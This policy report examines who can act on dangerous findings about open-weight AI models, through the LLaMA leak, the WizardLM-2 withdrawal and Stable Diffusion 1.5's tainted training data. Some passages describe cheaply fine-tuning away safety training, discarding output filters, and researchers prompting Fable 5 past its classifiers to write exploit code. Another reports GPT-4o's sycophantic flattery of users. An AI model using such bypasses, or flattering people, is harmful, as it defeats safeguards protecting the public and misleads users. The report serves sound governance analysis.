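# Dangerous findings about open-weight AI models after release: who can act on them

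## What changes when a model's weights are public

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and use to run the model. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on servers that the developer or a licensed partner controls, and users send them requests over the internet.

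The difference matters most when a problem is discovered after release. Researchers may show that a model gives real help with a cyberattack, that its safeguards are easy to remove, or that its training data included illegal images. In this report, a "finding" means evidence of this kind obtained after release. The developer of a closed model can change or switch off the copies everyone uses, but the developer of an open-weight model has no access to the copies on other people's machines. The response to a finding about an open-weight model therefore depends on a loose collection of companies, volunteers and public bodies, none of which controls all the copies.

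### Weights, downloads and derivatives

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to an input. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights against examples until the output becomes useful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending without paying for the training.

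Most developers who publish a model's weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Such a model is therefore not open source in the usual sense. Many developers also attach licence conditions, but these have limited force. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

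People usually download weights from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes files uploaded by others. The weights are ordinary files, so people can copy them to another disk, run them on their own computer or on rented servers, and upload them to a different site. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month, though the number of people downloading it may be lower.

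Many people who download a model then change it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of new examples, for instance to make the model better at legal drafting or in a minority language. Quantization compresses the model by storing its numbers less precisely, so it runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Each method produces a derivative, which its maker can upload under a new name and other people can use to make further derivatives.

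The same operations can remove safeguards. Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests mainly by fine-tuning it late in training, and further fine-tuning can undo this. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, collect several demonstrations, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Some developers now try to make models resist such fine-tuning, but according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps, a step being one small adjustment of the weights. Models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data have withstood thousands of steps, but even that many may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are separate programs, so a user who runs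 the model at home can leave them out.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken safeguards, even without bad intent. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of the original model is therefore little evidence of how safe its derivatives are. Thousands of text models altered specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation.

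### Takedown, withdrawal and recall

A takedown removes a model from one host, meaning anyone who stores the model for download or runs it for others. In a withdrawal, the developer deletes its own download page and stops offering the model. A recall would retrieve or disable the copies that users already have.

Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model when its developer learns of a serious problem. The developer withdraws the model, and the hub removes the copies that other users had uploaded there. New users can no longer get the model from either source, but the 10,000 downloaded copies still work, and anyone who has one can upload it to another site or share it privately. The hub can remove new uploads that it notices on its own pages, but not private copies. The developer has no technical means of recalling the downloaded copies, because ordinary weights files run without its permission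 and send nothing back to it. Statutes may give "recall" a legal meaning, but a recall order would not give the developer a way to reach those copies.

Researchers have looked at ways for developers to keep control of a model after releasing its weights. A developer could tie the model to particular secure hardware, or publish it in encrypted form and keep control of the key that prepares its inputs. Casper and colleagues regard both as niche options. The encryption methods can so far handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion. A model locked in this way would also no longer be open-weight in the normal sense.

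Takedown and withdrawal still have some use. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the main hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. Removal may be enough to stop somebody who wants to make abusive images on a whim, but it will hardly hinder a state or an organised criminal group.

Public weights also make flaws harder to fix. The operator of a closed model can install a fix for everyone at once, whereas an open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Tse and colleagues add that many applications may rest on a few base models, so a flaw in one of them can cause failures in many places together. People usually have a reason to patch a security hole in ordinary software, because they are its likely victims.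 But when the problem is that a model will help build malware, the users the fix is meant to stop are the most likely to keep the old version.

The developer also cannot see how a model is used once its weights are public. A company that serves a model from its own machines can check who its customers are, look for signs of abuse and close accounts, but with public weights there is no central point at which to do this. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), observed that modifications are hard to monitor unless the person responsible uploads the modified model publicly. Casper and colleagues add that if researchers cannot trace where models go, they also struggle to estimate harms and benefits or to find the points where intervention would work.

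These sources are not fully independent, because Casper contributed to the Safety Report and Bengio co-wrote Casper's paper. The framework by Tse and colleagues therefore adds some support by reaching the same view, since its co-developer, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself. The framework states that a closed model can be opened later but an open one "cannot be retroactively closed".

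### The actors and the five jobs

Several organisations may come between the developer and the final user. A hub stores the model's files. The maker of a derivative alters them and uploads the result. An inference provider runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. A deployer builds the model into a product such as a customer-service chatbot. Evaluators at universities, companies or public institutes test models they did not make. Governments can issue warnings, pass laws and give orders within their jurisdiction. One organisation may have several of these roles.

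Someone has to receive a finding, check whether it is true, decide how to respond, carry out the response, and tell affected users. The owner of a finding is whoever others expect to do these jobs. With an open-weight model, the jobs could fall to the following actors.

| Job | Who could do it | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | The developer, a hub, or a government body with a reporting channel; a derivative's maker for that derivative | The person with the evidence may not know whom to contact |
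| Check | Outside evaluators, the developer, government testers | A result for one version may not hold for its derivatives |
| Decide | The developer, hub, inference provider and deployer, each for its own service; a government for those under its jurisdiction | Nobody can decide for every copy |
| Act | The developer by withdrawal or a corrected version; a hub by takedown or gating; a provider by ending service or adding filters; a derivative's maker by rebuilding; a deployer by changing models | Private copies keep working |
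| Tell users | The developer and hub by public notice; providers and deployers by writing to their customers | People who downloaded anonymously, or got the files second-hand |

(Gating means making users identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval before they can download.)

Inference providers deserve more attention than they usually get, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and many users will rent access instead of buying it. A provider can look at customers' requests and cut a customer off, which the original developer can no longer do. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and skill. Providers would therefore reach a large share of ordinary users but miss some of the most worrying ones, who can afford their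 own machines.

An open-weight model also often passes through many hands in different countries, and Casper and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to say who should answer for a harm. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### What the developer of a closed model can do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the dates. The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions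 the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published an explanation on 2 May.

One company thus did all five jobs, and the faulty version was out of use about five days after it first appeared. OpenAI acted this quickly even though it had misjudged the update before launch. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because trials with a small number of users had gone well. Casper and colleagues compare the episode with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the instructions in other people's installations, watched their conversations for signs of trouble, or replaced their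 files.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was more contentious. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past these safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to end access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export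 Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders know its terms largely from Anthropic.

Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and the new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. When the classifier blocks a request, the user now gets a notice and an older model answers instead.

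In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow bypass. Customers had no copies to recall, but withdrawing the model had the same effect because no one could keep using it. In later tests, Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, a result it had an obvious interest in. One of those models was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, which had published the weights of the earlier Kimi K2. When a model's weights are public, a similar order could stop the developer from supplying new copies, but anyone who already had the files could keep using them.

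Even though Anthropic controlled Fable 5, no single party was clearly in charge of the finding about it. Amazon's researchers produced the evidence, the government decided on the response, and Anthropic received a letter that, by its account, gave no details of the security concern. But once the government had decided, Anthropic could carry out the decision for every user. It could also repair the safeguard, test the repair with the government and put the same model back into service. An open-weight developer could repair and test its own copy, but could not apply the repair to anyone else's.

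### The case for open weights

The same lack of central control has advantages for users. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an outside company. People without a reliable internet connection can use one offline. Developers can adapt a model to languages and professions that large firms neglect, without paying to train their own. The Fable 5 episode also shows the danger of depending on a few suppliers, because customers lost the model within hours of an order whose merits the company disputed. Users of a downloaded model would have kept it, which is an argument for open weights if the government's alarm was mistaken, but the main problem with them if it was justified.

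Public weights also help produce findings, because outside researchers can examine a model's internal workings, check its developer's claims and attack it with the tools a real adversary would use. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing, but not enough for the most exhaustive testing. More scrutiny makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a flaw, and finding it does not enable them to fix the copies already in circulation.

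How far these benefits outweigh the risks depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues say the benefits may outweigh the risks for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite that judgment without the condition about capability, which makes it sound more favourable to open release than it is. Toh and Jain would keep weights open for less capable systems and oppose publication only at the frontier. This distinction matters more as open-weight models get closer to the frontier. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Tse and colleagues still conclude that developers should set stricter limits before publishing weights than before offering a closed model, because developers will have few ways to reduce the risk after publication.

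## LLaMA and WizardLM-2: developers try to take weights back

In March 2023 Meta tried to contain LLaMA, a language model that had leaked to the public. In April 2024 Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours of its researchers publishing it. Meta acted because it had lost control over who received the weights, and Microsoft because it had released the model without a test that its own rules required. Neither had evidence that its model was dangerous, but both wanted to stop outsiders from getting copies, as a developer would after a serious finding. The two episodes therefore give a fair idea of what a developer can do in that situation.

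### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of the leak, people at research institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations could request the weights if they agreed to a noncommercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case.

About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which doesn't keep files on a central server. People who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so anyone who downloads the file can then supply it to others. One user proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page. Others soon put the model on ordinary websites, including GitHub and Hugging Face.

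Meta could ask websites to remove LLaMA. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had posted an update about a takedown request from Meta against one user's LLaMA repository. On 20 March, a firm called OpSec Online wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf in a letter published as Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). The firm claimed copyright in LLaMA for Meta and asked GitHub to block access to a repository called llama-dl. It also alleged, after looking at a sample, that all or most of the repository's forks (copies under other users' accounts) infringed to the same extent. Because the network of llama-dl and its forks contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them.

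A single letter could reach 403 repositories, and Meta did not have to show that LLaMA was harmful or identify every person who had copied it. But the letter had no effect on the torrent. To stop it, Meta would have had to pursue the people sharing the files, many of them anonymous and outside the United States.

Three months later, in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Mark Zuckerberg dated 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley still described LLaMA as available to anyone in the world. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, given how few protections it had built into the release. As an example, they wrote that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note from somebody pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA would write it. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large firms from dominating the field, but warned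 that a model like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

The senators treated Meta as responsible for dealing with the problem. They asked what it had done since the release to track the model's distribution and use, and asked for copies of any takedown notices. They did not ask Meta to get the weights back, and a letter from two senators could not have forced it to. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an approach based on open science.

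On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 with weights for the public. AboutCode's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement 2023* (2023) reproduces the licence, which sets terms for using, copying, distributing and modifying the model. Meta had stopped trying to limit the weights to researchers it had approved. Its campaign against the leaked copies also became much less useful, since people who wanted a Llama model could now get a newer one lawfully.

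### The WizardLM-2 withdrawal

WizardLM-2's developers published it themselves, so there was no leak. WizardLM, a team of Microsoft researchers, announced three models on 15 April 2024. It released the weights of two: a small one with 7 billion parameters and a large one, called 8x22B, with 141 billion. The third, with 70 billion, was due in the following days. The team had made the large model by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral AI.

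The WizardLM team soon removed the weights and apologised when a user asked whether it planned to bring them back. It said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well, and had accidentally missed a required toxicity test. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the models again. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report by The Information, in which an employee said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication and that it tested whether a model would carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content.

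Press reports said WizardLM-2 was removed a few hours after its release. The timestamps encoded in the IDs of the team's Twitter announcement and its Hugging Face apology are just under 14 hours apart. The weights were already gone when the apology appeared, so they stayed up for less than 14 hours after the announcement.

In that time, several people downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face. The user alpindale published the main copy of the large model, and a model description on Hugging Face (2024) names another user, lucyknada, as the source of the small one. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove WizardLM-2 from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

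People were still downloading these copies more than two years after the withdrawal. Hugging Face's page for alpindale's copy, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, saved in July 2026, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers, offered both sizes and had counted about 615,000 downloads, probably by a smaller number of people.

### Inference providers and the missing test

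Companies that ran the model for paying customers had to decide for themselves whether to keep offering it. OctoAI, an inference provider, had launched WizardLM-2 8x22B shortly before Microsoft withdrew it. The company kept it available and, within the week, had a partner firm, Vijil, test it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* gives the model a score of 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the Mixtral model it was built on and 92.93 for the older Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

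Vijil used 9,900 prompts in nine groups. Some prompts were meant to draw out insults, threats, profanity or sexual content, and a separate program judged whether each answer was toxic. The overall scores for WizardLM-2 and its base model are plain averages of their nine group scores. The same calculation for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct gives 98.49, not the published 92.93. If the group scores are right, WizardLM-2 was about as safe on this test as the older Mixtral model, and its apparent lead came from a mistake in the older model's overall score.

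The improvement over the base model was still large, which makes it less likely that WizardLM-2 was unusually abusive. However, OctoAI was selling access to the model, and Vijil was selling its testing service. Only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks, meaning deliberate attempts to get around a model's restraint, and WizardLM-2 did slightly worse on these than the other two models. The test also did not measure whether the model could help with hacking or weapons. It could not replace Microsoft's own review, which may have used different prompts and a different standard for passing. WizardLM's apology promised a test but gave no result, so the only scores available to OctoAI's customers came from the company selling them the model.

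Other providers served the model for much longer. Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) lists alpindale's copy, with a publication date of 16 April 2024, one day after the original release. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to different providers, still listed the model at $0.62 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in October 2026. The later version of OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* records that no provider had served the model there since 18 November 2026, 31 months after the withdrawal. Providers may have dropped the model because it was old and few customers wanted it, so the end of service is poor evidence that Microsoft's decision eventually took effect.

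### Copyright notices and licences

A copyright takedown notice works only if the sender has a claim to the weights, the person sharing them lacks permission, and the host complies. Meta could argue that the people sharing LLaMA lacked permission, because it had given the weights only to approved researchers under a restrictive licence. Its claim to the weights was less certain, because copyright protects original human expression and a training program computes the weights automatically. A developer can argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and the model's design, but a critic can reply that these choices do not make the resulting numbers a work of authorship, just as choosing a machine's settings does not make its output one. In its letter to GitHub, Meta asserted ownership without addressing these questions.

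GitHub did not have to settle the question either. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a host can avoid liability for its users' infringement if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after a proper notice, so it has a strong reason to comply first. If a user who thinks the notice is wrong sends a counter-notice, GitHub promises in its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* to restore the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner starts legal action. A developer with a doubtful claim can therefore get copies removed for a time, but if the uploader contests the removal, the developer must go to court to keep them down.

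Microsoft was in a weaker position because it had given permission. WizardLM had released both models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the material, including for profit, provided they keep the licence and certain notices with it. The copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable, and extends to everyone who later receives a copy. Microsoft could stop offering the files itself, but alpindale did not need its continued consent to offer them. To file a copyright notice against alpindale's page, Microsoft would have had to allege that offering the files was unlawful, when the licence expressly allowed it.

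The models had appeared in Microsoft's official account on Hugging Face, so anyone who downloaded them there had every reason to believe that the company had agreed to the licence. Microsoft might still have argued that the researchers had no authority to grant it before the safety board approved the release, but it would then have had to tell thousands of developers that they could not rely on a licence it had published. Whether or not Microsoft ever made that argument, alpindale's copy was still on Hugging Face in 2026. A hub may choose to remove a model under its own rules even when copyright gives the developer no grounds to demand it.

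Meta's later licences give it more room to act. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, an analysis of the terms for Llama 3, Meta may end the licence of a user who breaches it, and the user must then delete the weights and any derivatives. In theory, this comes close to a recall. More recently, a software project removed its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled after a legal notice from Meta, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

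Such a clause helps most against people who can be found and who care about the law. Meta must know that someone has the weights, and it cannot check whether they have deleted every private copy. The clause also applies only after a breach. If a researcher discovered that Llama 3 gives real help to people making a weapon, Meta could end the licence of a user who had tried to build one, because its terms forbid that, but it could not end the licence of a translation company using the same weights lawfully. To cover that company too, a developer would need a clause that ends everyone's permission when the developer declares a model unsafe. Businesses would be reluctant to build on a model with such a licence, since the developer could shut down their products at any time.

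### What withdrawal still achieves

Withdrawing weights works best when nobody outside the developer has received them. WizardLM's 70-billion-parameter model was still unreleased when the team withdrew the other two, and Ollama's page listed it as "coming soon" about a year after the small model was uploaded. The few days' delay between releases probably kept more of the model family out of circulation than the deletion did.

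Withdrawing weights that are already out may reduce the number of new users, though these cases do not show by how much. Nobody knows how many people would have downloaded WizardLM-2 from Microsoft if it had stayed up. Removing a model from the main hosting sites may well put off casual users, as Bengio and colleagues argue, but copies of WizardLM-2 stayed on those sites, and a person looking for it on Hugging Face only had to choose a different uploader. The withdrawal also attracted attention, with OctoAI describing a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed that the model must be toxic and wanted it for that reason.

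Withdrawing a model can also warn companies that use it, and OctoAI did commission a test because of the news. But the copies were distributed without the warning. The description on alpindale's page repeats the original announcement and does not mention the withdrawal or the missing test. Ollama and OpenRouter likewise presented WizardLM-2 as a leading model from Microsoft. OctoAI hosted it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a customer who had read about the withdrawal might not have recognised the model. A developer that deletes its download page also loses the most obvious place to post a warning. It could instead remove the files but leave the page up with an explanation for people who search for the model later.

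Finally, withdrawal ends official support. Users of a re-upload cannot expect the developer to correct faults or answer questions, which matters more to a business than to a hobbyist. The withdrawal also affected people who had never used WizardLM-2, because the team made its older models and datasets private too. Users had been downloading these older models more than 100,000 times a month in total. Delangue warned on Hugging Face that their removal would break some demos, apologised for the disruption, and tried to reach the team and Microsoft. Hugging Face's later *WizardLM Team* page lists ten models, including an older one for writing code.

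## Stable Diffusion 1.5: a warning about training data with no agreed recipient

Unlike WizardLM-2, which clearly came from Microsoft, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with public weights, had no undisputed developer. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services, reported that a dataset used to train the model contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A nonprofit had compiled the dataset, a university group and two companies had contributed to the model, and Hugging Face was distributing it. The nonprofit took the dataset down the day before the report came out, but the best-known copy of the model stayed up for another eight months.

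### The Stanford study

The nonprofit LAION built its dataset LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The dataset lists about 5.8 billion image addresses, each with a caption and some automatic scores, but does not contain the images themselves. Anyone who wants to train a model on it downloads the images from those addresses.

In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, said that the work began in about September 2023. An outsider who believed the dataset contained problematic content had come to the Observatory after failing to get anyone to act. The outsider's sample produced no matches, but Thiel's team then tested the entries it considered most likely to be illegal.

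For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel's team (2023) submitted image addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The team then looked for entries similar to the confirmed ones, and ran a classifier from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn on candidates that PhotoDNA did not recognise. It also compared exact file fingerprints with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to examine such material, checked results where it could. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed none of the material.

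Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel thought the true number was higher. About 30% of the addresses his team checked no longer worked, and his "gut feeling" was that the dataset might hold two to five times as many as the team found.

LAION disputes the larger estimates. It later compared fingerprints of the original images with about 16 million supplied by the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, together with Thiel's list. LAION (2024) reports 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008, and calls this an upper limit. The check is good evidence against claims of many thousands of known images, but it can't count images that no child-safety organisation had yet catalogued, and exact fingerprints miss catalogued images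 if anyone has altered the file even slightly.

### LAION withdraws and cleans the dataset

LAION complains that it heard about the report from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy. Both accounts can be true if a journalist supplied the copy. On 19 December LAION took its datasets down "in an abundance of caution" (LAION, 2023) and urged people who held copies to delete or clean them. LAION has a point about the short notice, since it acted within a day of finding out. But the outsider who approached Stanford had already tried other ways to get action.

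404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders acknowledged as early as 2021 that such material might get into their datasets. LAION had built filters to keep the material out, but Thiel argued that a child-safety organisation could have helped it remove every known image during collection. Common Crawl's director said it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan the data it took.

The dataset's storage system kept a record of every change, so if LAION had removed only the illegal entries, anyone could have found their addresses by comparing the old and new versions. LAION therefore removed many millions of other entries at the same time. One cleaned version leaves out about 65 million entries and a stricter one about 176 million. Someone with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which few entries were illegal.

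LAION released the cleaned versions, called Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, and asks users for their affiliation before giving them access. LAION could not make anyone replace an old copy. Thorn searched Hugging Face and found what appeared to be an old copy, which Hugging Face disabled after Thorn's report went through the usual moderation process.

LAION's Hugging Face page for one cleaned version of its dataset is also misleading. It lists several models as "trained or fine-tuned" on the cleaned data, but their files were last updated in October 2023, ten months before that data existed. The list probably carried over from the old dataset, but a reader could easily conclude that these models were trained only on cleaned data.

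### Why the model stayed the same

Training uses the examples in a dataset to adjust an image generator's weights, and the generator then makes pictures without consulting the dataset. Deleting an example after training therefore leaves the weights unchanged. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) notes that training on a cleaned dataset would produce different weights. Someone would therefore have to train a replacement model.

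Retraining version 1.5 on clean data would mean starting from the beginning. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face, its developers built version 1.5 from version 1.2, and version 1.2 from version 1.1, training on LAION data each time. Repeating only the last stage on clean data would keep whatever the model had learned in the earlier stages. The card lists an estimated 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for version 1.

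The study also did not establish how many of the illegal images the model had learned from. The developers trained on only parts of LAION-5B, starting with its English-language part, about 2 billion entries, and moving on to smaller selections, mostly chosen for size and visual appeal. The card's figures imply that the first stage processed about 485 million images, so it may have reached only a quarter of the English part. When LAION checked Thiel's fingerprints against the dataset, 788 of the 1,714 matches were in the English part. With so many matches, training very likely included some illegal images, but 1,008 is not a count of them. The number could even be higher, because the developers may have downloaded pictures in 2022 that had disappeared by the time Thiel looked.

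The study also does not show that these images gave the model its ability to produce abusive ones. A generator can learn this directly from CSAM, but it can also combine things it has learned separately, which Thorn lists as a second route. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, the illegal images probably had some influence on the output, but might not "drastically" influence it beyond what the model could do by combining concepts. To measure that influence, researchers would have to train the model both with and without the illegal images, and they could hardly train it with them lawfully.

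In June 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*, by Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, had already reported that offenders were using open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. Thorn says the research identified version 1.5 as one of those generators. There were therefore two separate reasons to retire the model. The first was that it could produce this material and people were using it to do so, which would have been a reason to act even if its training data had contained no abuse images. The second was that its makers had trained it on records of real children's abuse, which would wrong those children even if it did not affect the model's output. Retraining on clean data would address the second problem but might leave much of the first.

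### Who was responsible for version 1.5

Runway, a New York company that makes AI video and image tools, published version 1.5 in October 2022. The model built on earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Stability AI, a London company, supplied the computing power. Thorn says Stability AI and Hugging Face both helped pay for LAION-5B.

Stability AI immediately asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, and a Hugging Face employee made the request public in julien-c's thread *Report : Legal issue(s)*. Hugging Face said it did not know what Stability AI and Runway had agreed. It left the model up with a notice that the rights were in dispute, and asked both companies to explain themselves, in the thread if possible. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He named a Runway employee and a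 Munich researcher as the model's developers, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

Runway's copy stayed online after the episode, but it was still unsettled who would answer for it. When the Stanford report appeared fourteen months later, Stability AI had good reason to distance itself from the model. It told O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, that it had not released the older version and hosted only filtered ones. This was accurate but incomplete, because the company had paid for the computing and had once claimed the model as its property. In 2026, its safety page, *Stable Safety*, still limited one commitment to versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI".

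Stability AI could not delete Runway's repository, and it had given up trying to have Hugging Face delete it. The licence was also an obstacle. According to terms quoted by a commenter in the Hugging Face thread, it granted an irrevocable right to redistribute the model and its derivatives, much as Apache 2.0 did for WizardLM-2. Stability AI did offer an alternative in Stable Diffusion 2, having filtered sexual images out of its training data. Users protested. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, replied that no critic could explain why a model should include both such images and pictures of children. Users who preferred the old version could keep using it.

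### From the report to Runway's removal

The Observatory recommended that models based on version 1.5 without safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". It had reported the web addresses of the images to the American and Canadian child-protection centres, which could seek their removal from websites. The recommendation about models had no comparable recipient. Thiel told O'Brien and Hadero that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering the model, and criticised Civitai, a hub popular with makers of AI pornography, for its lack of safeguards. Civitai did not respond to the reporters. Hugging Face said it regularly worked with regulators and child-safety groups to remove abusive material. The reporters' article did not mention Runway, which could have deleted the main repository that day.

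On 29 December Thiel told Hendrix that he knew of no action against the models, even though most of the harm came from them rather than the dataset. In May 2024 representatives of a California technology-policy initiative took up the matter with Thorn, which later advised David Evan Harris and David Willner on an essay about the hubs that distributed the model. In August Thorn sent them a draft of its case study so that they had the full list of organisations involved.

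Harris then asked Runway why the model was still public. Days later, on 29 August 2024, Runway removed it from Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That was 253 days after the Stanford report and one day before LAION released its cleaned data. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models and code that it no longer actively maintained. The timing suggests that Harris's question contributed to the removal, though Runway may have been planning it anyway. A Hugging Face representative told Harris and Willner that Hugging Face had not taken the model down itself.

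Runway did not mention child safety in its explanation, and people who later looked for the model at its old address did not learn of the problem there. In aki0327's thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, one user mistook the 404 error for a fault in the licence form. Someone replied that the repository was gone and recommended another with the same content. On its Hugging Face page, Runway says only that it no longer maintains an account there and refers visitors to the hub's general list of models.

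### The remaining copies and derivatives

In November 2024 Thorn could find no sign that GitHub, Civitai or the users who had uploaded version 1.5 there had removed it, as Runway had. On Hugging Face, Comfy-Org offered an archival copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, for testing older software, and described one of the files as identical to Runway's. A year after Runway removed the model, Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a conversion for its own devices, was still listed, and the inference provider DeepInfra was still advertising the model. A mirror of Runway's repository was on Hugging Face in August 2026. Its model card warns that the training data included adult material, but does not mention the Stanford finding.

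Some people have legitimate reasons to keep the model. Thiel himself said that researchers still needed to study how it was made and how the material had affected its training. That need would justify giving approved researchers access, but it is a weaker argument for letting anyone download the model.

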